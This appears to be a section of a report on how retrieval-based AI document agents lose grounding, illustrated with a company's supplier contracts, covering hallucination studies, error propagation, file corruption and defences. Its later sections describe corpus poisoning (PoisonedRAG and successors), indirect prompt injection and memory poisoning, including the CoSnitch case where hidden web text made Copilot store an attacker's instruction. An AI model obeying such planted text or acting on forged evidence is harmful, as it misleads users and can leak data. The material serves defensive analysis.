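Joren and colleagues found that models often answer even when they lack evidence. A failed search can therefore leave an employee with a wrong answer, whereas a model that declined would only have wasted some of their time. The study ran models from 2024 on about 1,450 questions from three public collections and separated the questions that came with sufficient context from those that didn't. In one collection, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context. The larger models did well when the context was sufficient,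 but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Retrieved text also seemed to make models less cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that fall is desirable, because retrieval made many of the questions answerable. More worryingly, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Part of that rise may come from harder questions in the insufficient group, but the likely explanation, which Joren and colleagues also suggest, is that the mere presence of related text raises a model's confidence. A document agent will usually retrieve related text, since a search through supplier files nearly always returns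 something about suppliers.

Joren and colleagues advise against declining every question whose context fails the sufficiency test, because the models answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context, from memory, by inference or by a lucky guess. They instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline when the combined score fell below a threshold. The share of correct answers among the questions it answered rose by 2–10%.

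A lenient grounding threshold makes sense for general knowledge, but less so for contracts. A model has no memory of a private contract to fall back on, and an employee can't check a notice period against the retrieved passages if none of them contains it. A company could reasonably set a strict threshold for contract work and accept more refusals.

The sufficiency test is also part of Rashtchian and Juan's 2026 system, for which Google claims a gain of "up to 34%". The baseline in the published experiment was Google's own RAG Engine, a single-pass system that already reorders its search results. The 34% was the largest gain on the factual test sets, and Google does not specify whether it is in percentage points or relative to the baseline. If it came from the 824-question test, on which the new system scored 90.1%, the baseline scored about 56% assuming percentage points, or about 67% assuming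 a relative gain.

Either would be a large improvement. But the new system differs from the baseline in other ways too, and the published results don't show how much the sufficiency test contributed. They measure whether answers are correct, not whether they are grounded. The model may also have known some of the answers already, since the sample question concerns public facts.

### The legal research tools of 2024

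Legal publishers made some of the boldest early promises about grounding. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims between March and May 2024. They registered 202 legal questions in advance, ran them through three commercial tools, and marked every response by hand. Another marker independently rechecked 48 responses and agreed with the original category for 85.4% of them.

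The study counts a response as hallucinated if it makes a false statement or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. A response is accurate if it is correct and properly supported, and incomplete if it refuses, fails to address the question or gives no citation. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43%, a figure that LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) takes from the same study. Retrieval helped, but far less than the publishers had claimed.

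Refusals need a separate count from hallucinations. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on about 17% of questions, a rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete responses to 62%, so close to half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

Individual errors show each of the three premises failing in real products. When asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI retrieved a real but unrelated case and attributed it to him. No passage in the database could have answered that question. Westlaw had the right Supreme Court case about fraudulent loans but stated the opposite of its holding, so its answer did not follow from the source. Lexis+ AI also presented the abortion-law standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022. This answer did follow from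 the source the tool linked to, a genuine later decision that still described *Casey* as law, but that source was out of date.

Magesh and colleagues consider errors with real citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open the source and read it closely to notice them. They also suggest that longer answers carry more risk because they contain more statements that could be wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a memo on forty contracts would contain many more such statements than either.

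The percentages are out of date. They describe products that were only months old in early 2024, and the publishers have had more than two years to improve those products.

### Newer scores

More recent models do better on many tests but still make unsupported claims. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives a model a document and a request. To pass, the response must answer the request fully and be "fully attributable" to the document (Google DeepMind, 2024). In results from December 2025, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% (Hacks/Hackers, *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*).

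A single unsupported claim is enough to fail a response, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of the claims were unsupported. If every response made ten independent claims and failed only because of unsupported ones, a 69% pass rate would require each claim to be supported about 96% of the time. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports lower claim-level scores, with retrieved evidence supporting between 78.8% and 86.4% of claims on four benchmarks. If the supplier memo contained 120 entries, three for each contract, those rates would leave between 16 and 25 of them unsupported. This estimate is rough, because copying a date from a clause is easier than answering many benchmark questions.

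Models hallucinate less when they can search for themselves, but a large share of the errors remains. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two further questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without, and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 38.2% with search, according to The Decoder's *new benchmark shows ai models still hallucinate far too often*. The questions are deliberately hard, the open web is a messier source than a contracts folder, and the scores predate the newest models, so they are better evidence of which errors persist than of how often an agent makes them today.

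*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well 35 models find facts that documents contain and avoid inventing facts that they don't. These abilities were largely separate, and some models that were equally good at finding facts differed dramatically in how often they made them up. Context length also mattered. GLM 4.6 had one of the lower fabrication rates at shorter lengths, but its rate was 69.53% at 200,000 tokens. The forty supplier contracts are about four times that long, and fitting them all into one context wouldn't stop a model from inventing a renewal date for a contract that has none.

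Even very recent models can be similarly accurate but differ in how well their answers are grounded. *MuninAI* compares two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, in the same research agent. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 86.9% and 87.4%, but the share of claims that could be traced to a retrieved passage was 8.8 percentage points higher for Qwen3.6. A company that chose between them by accuracy alone would miss this difference, which would affect employees who had to check the answers.

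Studies define grounding differently, so anyone comparing their scores has to check the definitions. Magesh and colleagues call a legal answer grounded only if its source is valid law that applies to the question, which is stricter than the usual meaning in computer science. *HalluHard* accepts support from a model's training as well as from supplied documents, so an answer from memory can count as grounded. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses "grounding" to mean accuracy on questions that a single document answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise a system as "93% grounded" under one of these definitions even if it would score far lower under another.

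### Why grounding is not a security boundary

All of these measures concern reliability, which is how often a system goes wrong when nobody is attacking it. A security boundary has to withstand deliberate attacks. Permission trimming aims to be such a boundary, because software decides whether the employee may open a file regardless of what the file contains. Grounding, by contrast, makes the model rely on the file's text, and in the supplier task an attacker may have written that text.

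Suppose a supplier emails the employee an annex stating that both sides have agreed to a renewal price of €120 per unit, when the real figure is €100. The agent finds the annex, and the sufficiency test passes because the annex contains a clear price. The memo reports €120 and links to the annex, so it passes the entailment check and scores 100% on both citation recall and precision. If the employee clicks the link, they see the same false sentence in what looks like an official document. Making the model more faithful to its sources would only make it repeat the false price more reliably.

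The supplier could also try to prevent an answer. Since contradictory context counts as insufficient, an annex that conflicts with the signed contract might make a careful system keep searching or decline to answer. That is better than giving a false price, but it still lets an outsider stop the work.

Checks on claims also do not cover an agent's actions. A call to a file-sharing function contains no claim that a source passage could support or contradict. An agent that obeyed an instruction hidden in a contract could share a whole folder with a stranger and still write a fully grounded memo.

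Grounding still has some value against attackers. A link to the annex helps an investigator trace the false price back to the supplier. The link check in EvidenT could also close the route that data took out of Microsoft 365 Copilot if software rejected every address that didn't belong to a retrieved document, in images as well as citations. Kabra and colleagues didn't test their system against attackers. Any protection from the check would come from conventional software enforcing a fixed rule that no document's text can alter, and wouldn't depend on how faithfully the model followed its sources.

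## How evidence is lost or altered between steps

An agent can misstate a contract because each step between the contract and the finished memo rewrites the text. For example, one model summarises the search results, another turns the summary into a note, and a third merges forty notes into a table. A single agent also rewrites text when it condenses its own memory to save space. Any rewrite can drop a condition that made a sentence true, or the link needed to check it. If the agent also edits stored files, its mistakes can end up in the sources.

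### One clause, four hand-offs

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, identify four errors that leave a claim without support. All four can happen to a single clause. Suppose a supplier's contract reads "Either party may end this agreement on thirty days' written notice", and an amendment raises the period to sixty days from January 2027. A separate price schedule sets a cancellation fee, but the agent never opens it. The clause then passes through four hand-offs, the points where one step's output becomes the next step's input:

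1. From the contract to a search summary. The model writes "thirty days' notice, no cancellation fee" and links to the contract. It invented the part about the fee, which Hirsch and colleagues call a hallucination.
2. From the summary to a research note. A second model reads the amendment and writes "thirty days' notice, sixty from January 2027, no cancellation fee". It keeps the link to the contract but adds none to the amendment, so the citations are incomplete.
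3. From the note to a comparison table. The model copies the wording into a row and drops the link.
4. From the table to the memo. The model that writes the memo relies on the row, although the row has no source, and takes a link to the contract from its list of opened files.

An employee who follows the link will find the thirty days in the contract and will probably trust the rest of the sentence. The sixty days are correct, but the linked text doesn't support them. The claim that there is no fee is false, and the company may discover this only when it cancels and receives a bill. Checking the memo against the table would reveal nothing wrong with the content, because every model after the first copied the false claim without changing it.

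### Judging each step against its own input

Hirsch and colleagues studied deep research systems, which divide a question among several models, search the web and write a long report with citations. They tested TrajectoryKit, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, which in May 2026 were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a public test. In each system, a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. AI-Q also has a "planner", and MS-Agent has a "reporter" that drafts the chapters.

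The usual check compares the final report with the original web pages. It can show that a claim lacks support, but not which step went wrong. Hirsch and colleagues instead judged each component against the text it had received, so an error inherited from an earlier step didn't count against it. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, tested each sentence in this order:

1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't support the whole sentence, the verdict is hallucination.
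2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the component relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the component dropped it.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these aren't enough, the citations are incomplete.

The judge stops at the first failure, so an invented sentence without a link counts only as a hallucination. Passages copied word for word get a simpler test of whether the source page still supports the extract when the extract is read alone.

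The study covered 20 research tasks, with up to ten sentences from each component per task. To check the judge, two graduate students independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The judge gave the same label in 76% of cases. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.71 between the two students and 0.62 between the judge and the settled labels. The judge is therefore a little less reliable than a second human reader, and small differences between components mean little.

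These were the shares of sentences or extracts with an error:

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Plan | 22.0% | none | none |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft report | none | 61.6% | none |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

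The components that handled one page at a time did best. TrajectoryKit's page summaries were worse than MS-Agent's, probably because TrajectoryKit uses a small open model for every job. AI-Q's summaries each covered up to three pages, and 62.0% of their sentences had an error. Merging sources probably explains part of this, since a model that combines pages has to keep track of which page each fact came from. But the summaries came from Tavily, a commercial search service whose model may be weak, and neither of the other systems had a comparable component.

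For the supplier contracts, these results support using an agent that reads one contract at a time and records each term with its source. The agent must still combine the contracts to compare them, but by then each term is at least linked to the contract it came from.

### Where the final errors came from

Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors back from the finished reports. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of AI-Q's final errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's.

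Tracing attributes 84.7% of AI-Q's bad claims to its orchestrator, although the table shows the orchestrator making far fewer errors than the researcher. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is the tracing method, which starts at the report and stops at the first component that made an error of its own. In the contract example, it would stop at the model that wrote the memo, because that model relied on an uncited row, and would never reach the summary where the missing fee was invented. The 84.7% is therefore the share of bad claims whose last error occurred in the orchestrator. A flawless orchestrator would not necessarily have removed all of those claims, because some may have been false before they reached it.

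About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. MS-Agent's final errors were mostly citation errors, partly because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the division of labour, although they didn't test this by changing the models.

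In one AI-Q report, a fabricated claim gained credibility as it passed between components. The search summary said that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and allied countries, but none of the retrieved pages contained this commitment. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator then shortened it to a plan to put the data into "shared" databases and kept the links. The researcher and orchestrator both passed their tests because they had represented their inputs correctly.

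Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks, and both seemed to help. In the first, they gave the orchestrator the original extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the second, they kept the notes but told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction, but the standard errors are between three and four points, so these gains could be partly luck. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. A separate score for report quality barely changed.

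The instruction mainly reduced the errors it named. Citation errors fell from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's mistakes, so hallucinations made up a larger share of the rest. Supplying the original text seems better for contracts because it removes a rewriting step. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, found a related effect in a small model that runs on a laptop. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%.

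All three systems in the study by Hirsch and colleagues searched the web, not company files. A folder of contracts has fewer irrelevant pages than the web, but its documents closely resemble one another, which may make it easier to attribute a term to the wrong supplier. Error rates on company files could therefore be higher or lower. The study also left out tables, where a comparison of forty contracts would put most of its dates and prices.

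### References that never existed

A citation can also link to a page that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in ten commercial systems' answers to questions from the same public test. They counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never stored a copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links, though some of these links may be to real pages that the archive never saved.

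The two deep research agents in the study invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that used a simpler search. This is weak evidence that more steps cause more invented links, because Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to linking to pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either product. Both agents date from 2025.

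Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed the test. In all these tests, a link passed if the page existed, whether or not it supported the claim, so every link in the Space Force example would have passed.

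Software that works on company files can check each citation against a list of everything the agent retrieved. Bloomberg's EvidenT, for example, rejects links to documents outside the retrieved set. Invented references to contracts should therefore be rare in a well-built product, but a real reference to the wrong clause is much harder to catch.

### Damage to the files themselves

The errors described so far affect the memo but leave the contracts intact. An agent that edits stored files can alter the documents themselves. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. The three Microsoft researchers took real text files from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and computer code, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the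 model must split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order.

If *s* is the original document and M is the model, one round trip works like this:

*t* = M(*s*, forward instruction)

*ŝ* = M(*t*, reverse instruction)

score = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

A perfect model would return the original document and score 100%. The function sim compares content, not wording, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms in a recipe doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowers the score a lot. Ingredients account for 40% of a recipe's score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. The main experiment ran 19 models through ten round trips in a row, or twenty edits. Each edit was a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, and nobody corrected the files in between. The model also received some related documents that it didn't need.

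Every model damaged the documents. These are the average scores for six of them:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping it practically intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% after twenty edits in only 11 of the 52 fields.

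A short trial would have been misleading, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but sixteen points apart after twenty. About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten points, while in other rounds the documents came back nearly perfect. An employee who carefully checks the first few edits could therefore find no errors, stop checking, and miss a later edit that badly damages the file.

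Stronger models also made errors that are harder to see. Weak models mostly deleted content, which an employee might notice because the file is shorter. With the strongest models, most of the loss came from content that was still in the file but wrong.

Giving models tools didn't stop them from losing or altering document content. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a basic agent program that could read files, write them and run code, and all four did worse with it than without it. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Losses were also greater in longer documents. After twenty edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% in those of about 10,000. A thirty-page supplier contract is about 20,000 tokens long.

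The 25% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong, or that one request to correct a date would destroy a quarter of a contract. Many of the benchmark's edits restructured the whole document, and office workers rarely ask for twenty such edits in a row without looking at the result. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the post gives no figures for the improvement. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-5.4's final score was almost 57 points higher than that of GPT-4o, which is sixteen months older.

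### Edits to Office files

Laban and colleagues used plain text, whereas companies mostly keep their records in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which also contain formulas, hidden sheets and linked charts. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested newer products on 170 tasks with such files. Each task required certain changes and specified what had to stay the same. OpenAI's Codex passed 42 of the 50 easy tasks and 44 of the 70 medium ones. Codex, WorkBuddy and Doubao passed none of the 50 hard tasks, which involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together, although they nearly always delivered files that opened normally.

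Several of the failures would be easy to miss in an office. In one task, WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to thirty days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice. In another, it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the current number, which looks right until someone updates the data. All eight of Codex's failures on the easy tasks occurred because a hidden worksheet had become visible. That hardly matters in a test file, but it could expose prices that a company had hidden before sharing the workbook with a supplier.

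A score of zero exaggerates how bad the results were. A single failed check failed the whole task, and with partial credit the three products averaged 44 to 51 points out of 100. Software did all the grading, and Wu and Wu acknowledge that it may have rejected harmless differences. People also do badly under such strict rules. In *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of formatting changes to Word files, human participants got every detail right in only 50.0% of fully specified tasks, compared with 62.9% for the best agent. However, an employee who formats a heading badly is unlikely to delete a payment condition in the process.

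### Why an altered file is worse than a wrong answer

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a contract, anyone who doubts the answer can check it against the unchanged contract. If an agent introduces an error while editing the contract, the file people would check contains that error.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to move the supplier contracts into a new template, and the agent changes the notice period in one of them from thirty days to ninety. A month later, a colleague asks about that supplier's notice period, and the search returns the altered clause. The answer "ninety days" passes every grounding check, just as the false price in the supplier's annex did, because those checks compare an answer with its source and can't detect that the source has changed.

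The agent may also copy the erroneous "ninety days" into a supplier register, a budget note and next year's memo. These documents will then agree with each other, which will look like confirmation to anyone who compares them. Employees also have less reason to question a clause in their own company's contract than an answer from an AI system.

Laban and colleagues found that early damage to a document can disrupt later work. In about 8% of the lowest-scoring editing steps, the model could no longer carry out the instructions, in some cases because earlier errors had removed the relevant part of the document. The study didn't test how damaged files affect later searches.

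The harm from altered evidence depends on which files the agent may edit. A signed contract usually survives as a PDF or on paper, and document systems often keep earlier versions, so a company can recover the correct clause once somebody suspects the new one is wrong. Price lists, supplier registers and internal policies are more exposed. They change often and usually have no signed original, so employees may have no reason to suspect that a new figure is an agent's mistake.

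## When the retrieved document is false, outdated or planted

A contract can mislead an agent even if no agent has edited it. Grounding relies on the retrieved passages being true and still in force, but similarity search doesn't check either condition, and a model usually can't determine either from the text. The passage may come from an old version, from one of two valid texts that disagree, or from a forgery.

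### Two versions of one contract

Suppose a search for one supplier's notice period returns two versions of the same contract. One sets thirty days and the other sixty.

In the most ordinary case, the company signed the thirty-day version in 2023, replaced it with the sixty-day version in 2025, and left the old file in the folder. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses almost the same example, a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, and notes that the question has nearly the same cosine similarity to both versions. The scores are close because the number is a small part of the text and the question doesn't contain it.

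A short amendment can be even harder to find, because the text it overrides may resemble the question more closely. In a software security example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a note announcing the fix for a flaw ranked 420th among 2,300 documents because it described a new release and shared few words with a question about the flaw. The system therefore answered that no fix existed. Parties can also amend a contract several times. In an example from *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026), a 2020 construction contract specifies Grade 25 concrete, and a reader has to trace changes through documents from 2022 and 2024 to learn that a station now needs Grade 40. An old contract often has no reference to its amendments for an agent to follow, because the parties wrote the contract before the amendments.

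Two valid documents can also conflict. Suppose the company signed English and Danish versions of a contract on the same day, and both are equally binding. The English version sets a period of thirty days and the Danish version sixty, because a translator made a mistake. Neither version is newer or more authentic, so better search wouldn't resolve the conflict. The agent should report both figures and leave the question to a lawyer.

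In the third case, the company only ever signed the thirty-day version. The supplier wants to make it harder for the company to leave, so it changes the number in a copy, dates the copy 2025 and emails it as the "current consolidated version". The agent can't distinguish this forgery from the honest replacement by the text alone, because the difference is whether both companies agreed to it.

### False facts and hidden commands

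The supplier's forgery is an example of corpus poisoning, which means planting false content in a document collection so that a search returns it and the model relies on it. Indirect prompt injection also uses planted text, but the text contains commands. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, calls the first kind of planted document "misleading evidence" and the second an "instruction-bearing payload". An agent that reads the forged notice period still does the task it was given, but with the wrong number, while an agent that obeys a hidden command does a different task.

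The two attacks therefore need different defences. Neither a filter for suspicious commands nor a ban on sending files outside the company would keep the forged number out of the memo. *DenialRAG* (2026) points out that someone planting false information doesn't need access to the model, its instructions or the company's servers, and lists internal wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties as possible entry points.

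Some planted text contains both a factual claim and a command. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft found 50 different prompts, from 31 legitimate businesses, designed to influence what AI assistants remember. The companies hid most of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A typical prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that follows the instruction stores a claim about who is reliable.

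Contracts can contain legitimate sentences that resemble planted instructions. For example, "This version replaces all earlier versions, which the parties shall disregard" is a statement about legal effect, but a model might treat it as an instruction to ignore the signed contract. A filter that removed every such sentence would also remove the best evidence of which version is in force.

### PoisonedRAG and later attacks

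Much of the research on corpus poisoning builds on *PoisonedRAG*, in which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false texts in three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each. They chose 100 questions for each collection and planted five texts per question. Each planted text opened with the question, so that the search would find it, and continued with a false passage of about thirty words. When the system used Google's PaLM 2, it gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections.

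The attacker in this study has to know the question in advance and be able to add texts to the collection. A supplier could easily do both, since customers predictably ask about notice periods and prices. In the harder version of the test, the attacker can't read the collection, query the model or inspect the search engine.

The success rates are less informative about how models weigh true evidence against false, because the model usually had nothing true to compare the planted texts with. The system passed it only five texts, and in the first collection about 96% of those were planted. When the system retrieved more than five texts, the extra ones were genuine and the attack succeeded less often.

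Zou and colleagues also tried the attack on a simple agent that wrote its own searches, and success fell to 72%, 58% and 52%. They don't explain the drop. The agent's queries may have differed from the questions the attacker had prepared for, but this is probably only part of the reason, because rewording the questions for the ordinary system reduced success only to 87%, 93% and 79%. An agent that searches several times also has more chances to find a true passage.

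These results are dated and come from tests of 2023 models on short questions about public facts. Later studies make the threat look more serious in some ways and less serious in others. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. This makes the threat to contracts more realistic, because an employee might notice five forged amendments but accept one.

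Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that older attacks weaken in systems that resemble commercial products. In these systems, a second model called a reranker re-sorts the passages that the search returns. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's relevance survives when software splits it into passages:

retention = (similarity of the question to the best single passage) / (similarity of the question to the whole document)

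Nie and colleagues found that rerankers reliably kept a passage only when its retention was about 0.70 or more. With the smallest passages in the comparison, PoisonedRAG's documents had a median retention of 0.32, and all of them fell below that threshold. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack in which each passage makes sense by itself. It reached a retention of 0.81, and only 7% of its documents fell below the threshold. In the main version of this attack, the attacker practises on open models of the same type as the victim's.

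Splitting may protect contracts less than these figures suggest. It works by cutting the false message into pieces, but a notice clause is short and complete in itself, so the supplier's forged contract would probably survive both steps with no special preparation.

Tran and colleagues list other weaknesses of published attacks. Many assume access to the internal workings of the search engine or model, which attackers of commercial products rarely have, and some produce unnatural text that a careful reader would notice. But other methods in the survey produce natural-looking documents with signs of authority. The survey also cites evidence that models prefer passages that form a coherent chain of reasoning, which a competent forger would write anyway.

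### Memory as a second collection

An attacker can also poison an agent's long-term memory, which Mishra and colleagues explain often works like document retrieval over the agent's own history. If the agent saved "this supplier requires sixty days' notice" from the forged contract, the entry could affect next year's memo even after someone had deleted the contract. The attacker may not need write access to the memory. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA that uses ordinary queries to make the agent save false records itself.

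*CoSnitch* (2026), a report from the security company Varonis, shows how a web page could do this in a real product, Microsoft's consumer assistant Copilot Personal (not Microsoft 365 Copilot). When a user asked Copilot to summarise a page, hidden text disguised as a configuration update contained a command to save an instruction to memory. Copilot saved it and returned a normal-looking summary. The entry had no expiry date and survived password changes, so it stayed active until the user found it in the settings and deleted it. In one demonstration, the researchers used the attack to plant a false memory that a known security flaw posed no risk.

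Varonis reported the problem to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used the attack. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives Microsoft's severity score as 8.8 out of 10, but that score covers a chain of three flaws. The other two concerned running prompts from a link and sending data out.

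Varonis, which sells security software, presents CoSnitch as a danger to enterprises. That is fair where employees connect work accounts to the consumer assistant, but CoSnitch isn't evidence that the business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had the same flaw. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes attacks on both products and includes a chapter on Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. Microsoft has since patched the flaws used in those attacks too.

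Memories can also go out of date without an attacker. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by loading them with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asking an ordinary question. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1 million. No system enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had ended, and others recorded the change but still returned the old policy.

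Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. They received only the text of each policy, without its date or status, so they could not tell which was valid. Shen and colleagues call giving agents only the text the standard way to build such applications. It is easy to improve on this, at least where the status exists. One system, mem0, withheld policies marked as expired unless the researchers changed a setting.

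### What the defences miss

A provenance label records who wrote a document and how it arrived. It would show that the sixty-day version came from the supplier by email, which would help a suspicious reader, but a genuine amendment would often have the same label. Shen and colleagues note that a revoked policy passes every provenance check, because the organisation really did write it. The same is true of a false entry by an employee who is allowed to edit the supplier register. A cryptographic signature proves who signed a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. For contracts, a company could require both parties' signatures, which the supplier can't produce alone, but price lists and internal notes rarely have two signatures.

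Version control works better against files that are outdated but not malicious. *VersionRAG* (2025) organises documents by version before searching them. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* reports that VersionRAG answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. *GVD* (Sediqin and Thoppanahalli, 2026) links versions of the same document and compares their individual rules. On 120 enterprise documents, it achieved F1 scores of 0.97 for grouping versions and 0.94 for rule-level consistency. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

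These systems can't find an amendment that nobody filed, and a rule of trusting the newest version would help a forger, who can put any date on a file. *GVD* partly addresses this by sending consequential changes to a person for review. The reviewer would still need evidence beyond the two files to decide which is genuine.

Source ranking would let the company prefer its legal archive to email attachments. Tran and colleagues describe one such system, RAGRank, which adds the source's authority to the search score. This would defeat the emailed forgery, though a genuine amendment would also rank low until someone filed it in the archive. The method fails if the supplier can upload files to the trusted folder, because the forgery then gets the folder's rank. Microsoft's researchers warn of the same problem on websites, where an assistant that trusts a site may also trust its comment section.

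Several defences rely on agreement among sources. RobustRAG, another system in the survey, generates a separate answer from each passage and then combines them, so that a few false passages can't control the result. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, instead prevent each document from influencing how the model processes the documents after it, as it normally would. Their method substantially outperformed ordinary processing against a range of attacks.

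Agreement between documents is only useful if the sources are independent, and in contract files they often aren't. The supplier can repeat "sixty days" in a cover letter, an invoice and the forged contract, so that all three agree. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) presents a distributed attack on retrieval systems, so an attacker need not put everything in one file. Agreement can also favour the wrong answer without any fraud, since internal files that all copied the 2023 contract would outnumber the one valid amendment. For contracts, a single authoritative document should often outweigh any number of copies.

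Restricting who can add or change files is the most direct defence against strangers. It works poorly for a document agent that also searches email, because strangers can send email. Suppliers also need to send contracts, and some employees need to edit records. Zou and colleagues name insiders as a route into private company collections, and write restrictions don't stop an insider who already has write access.

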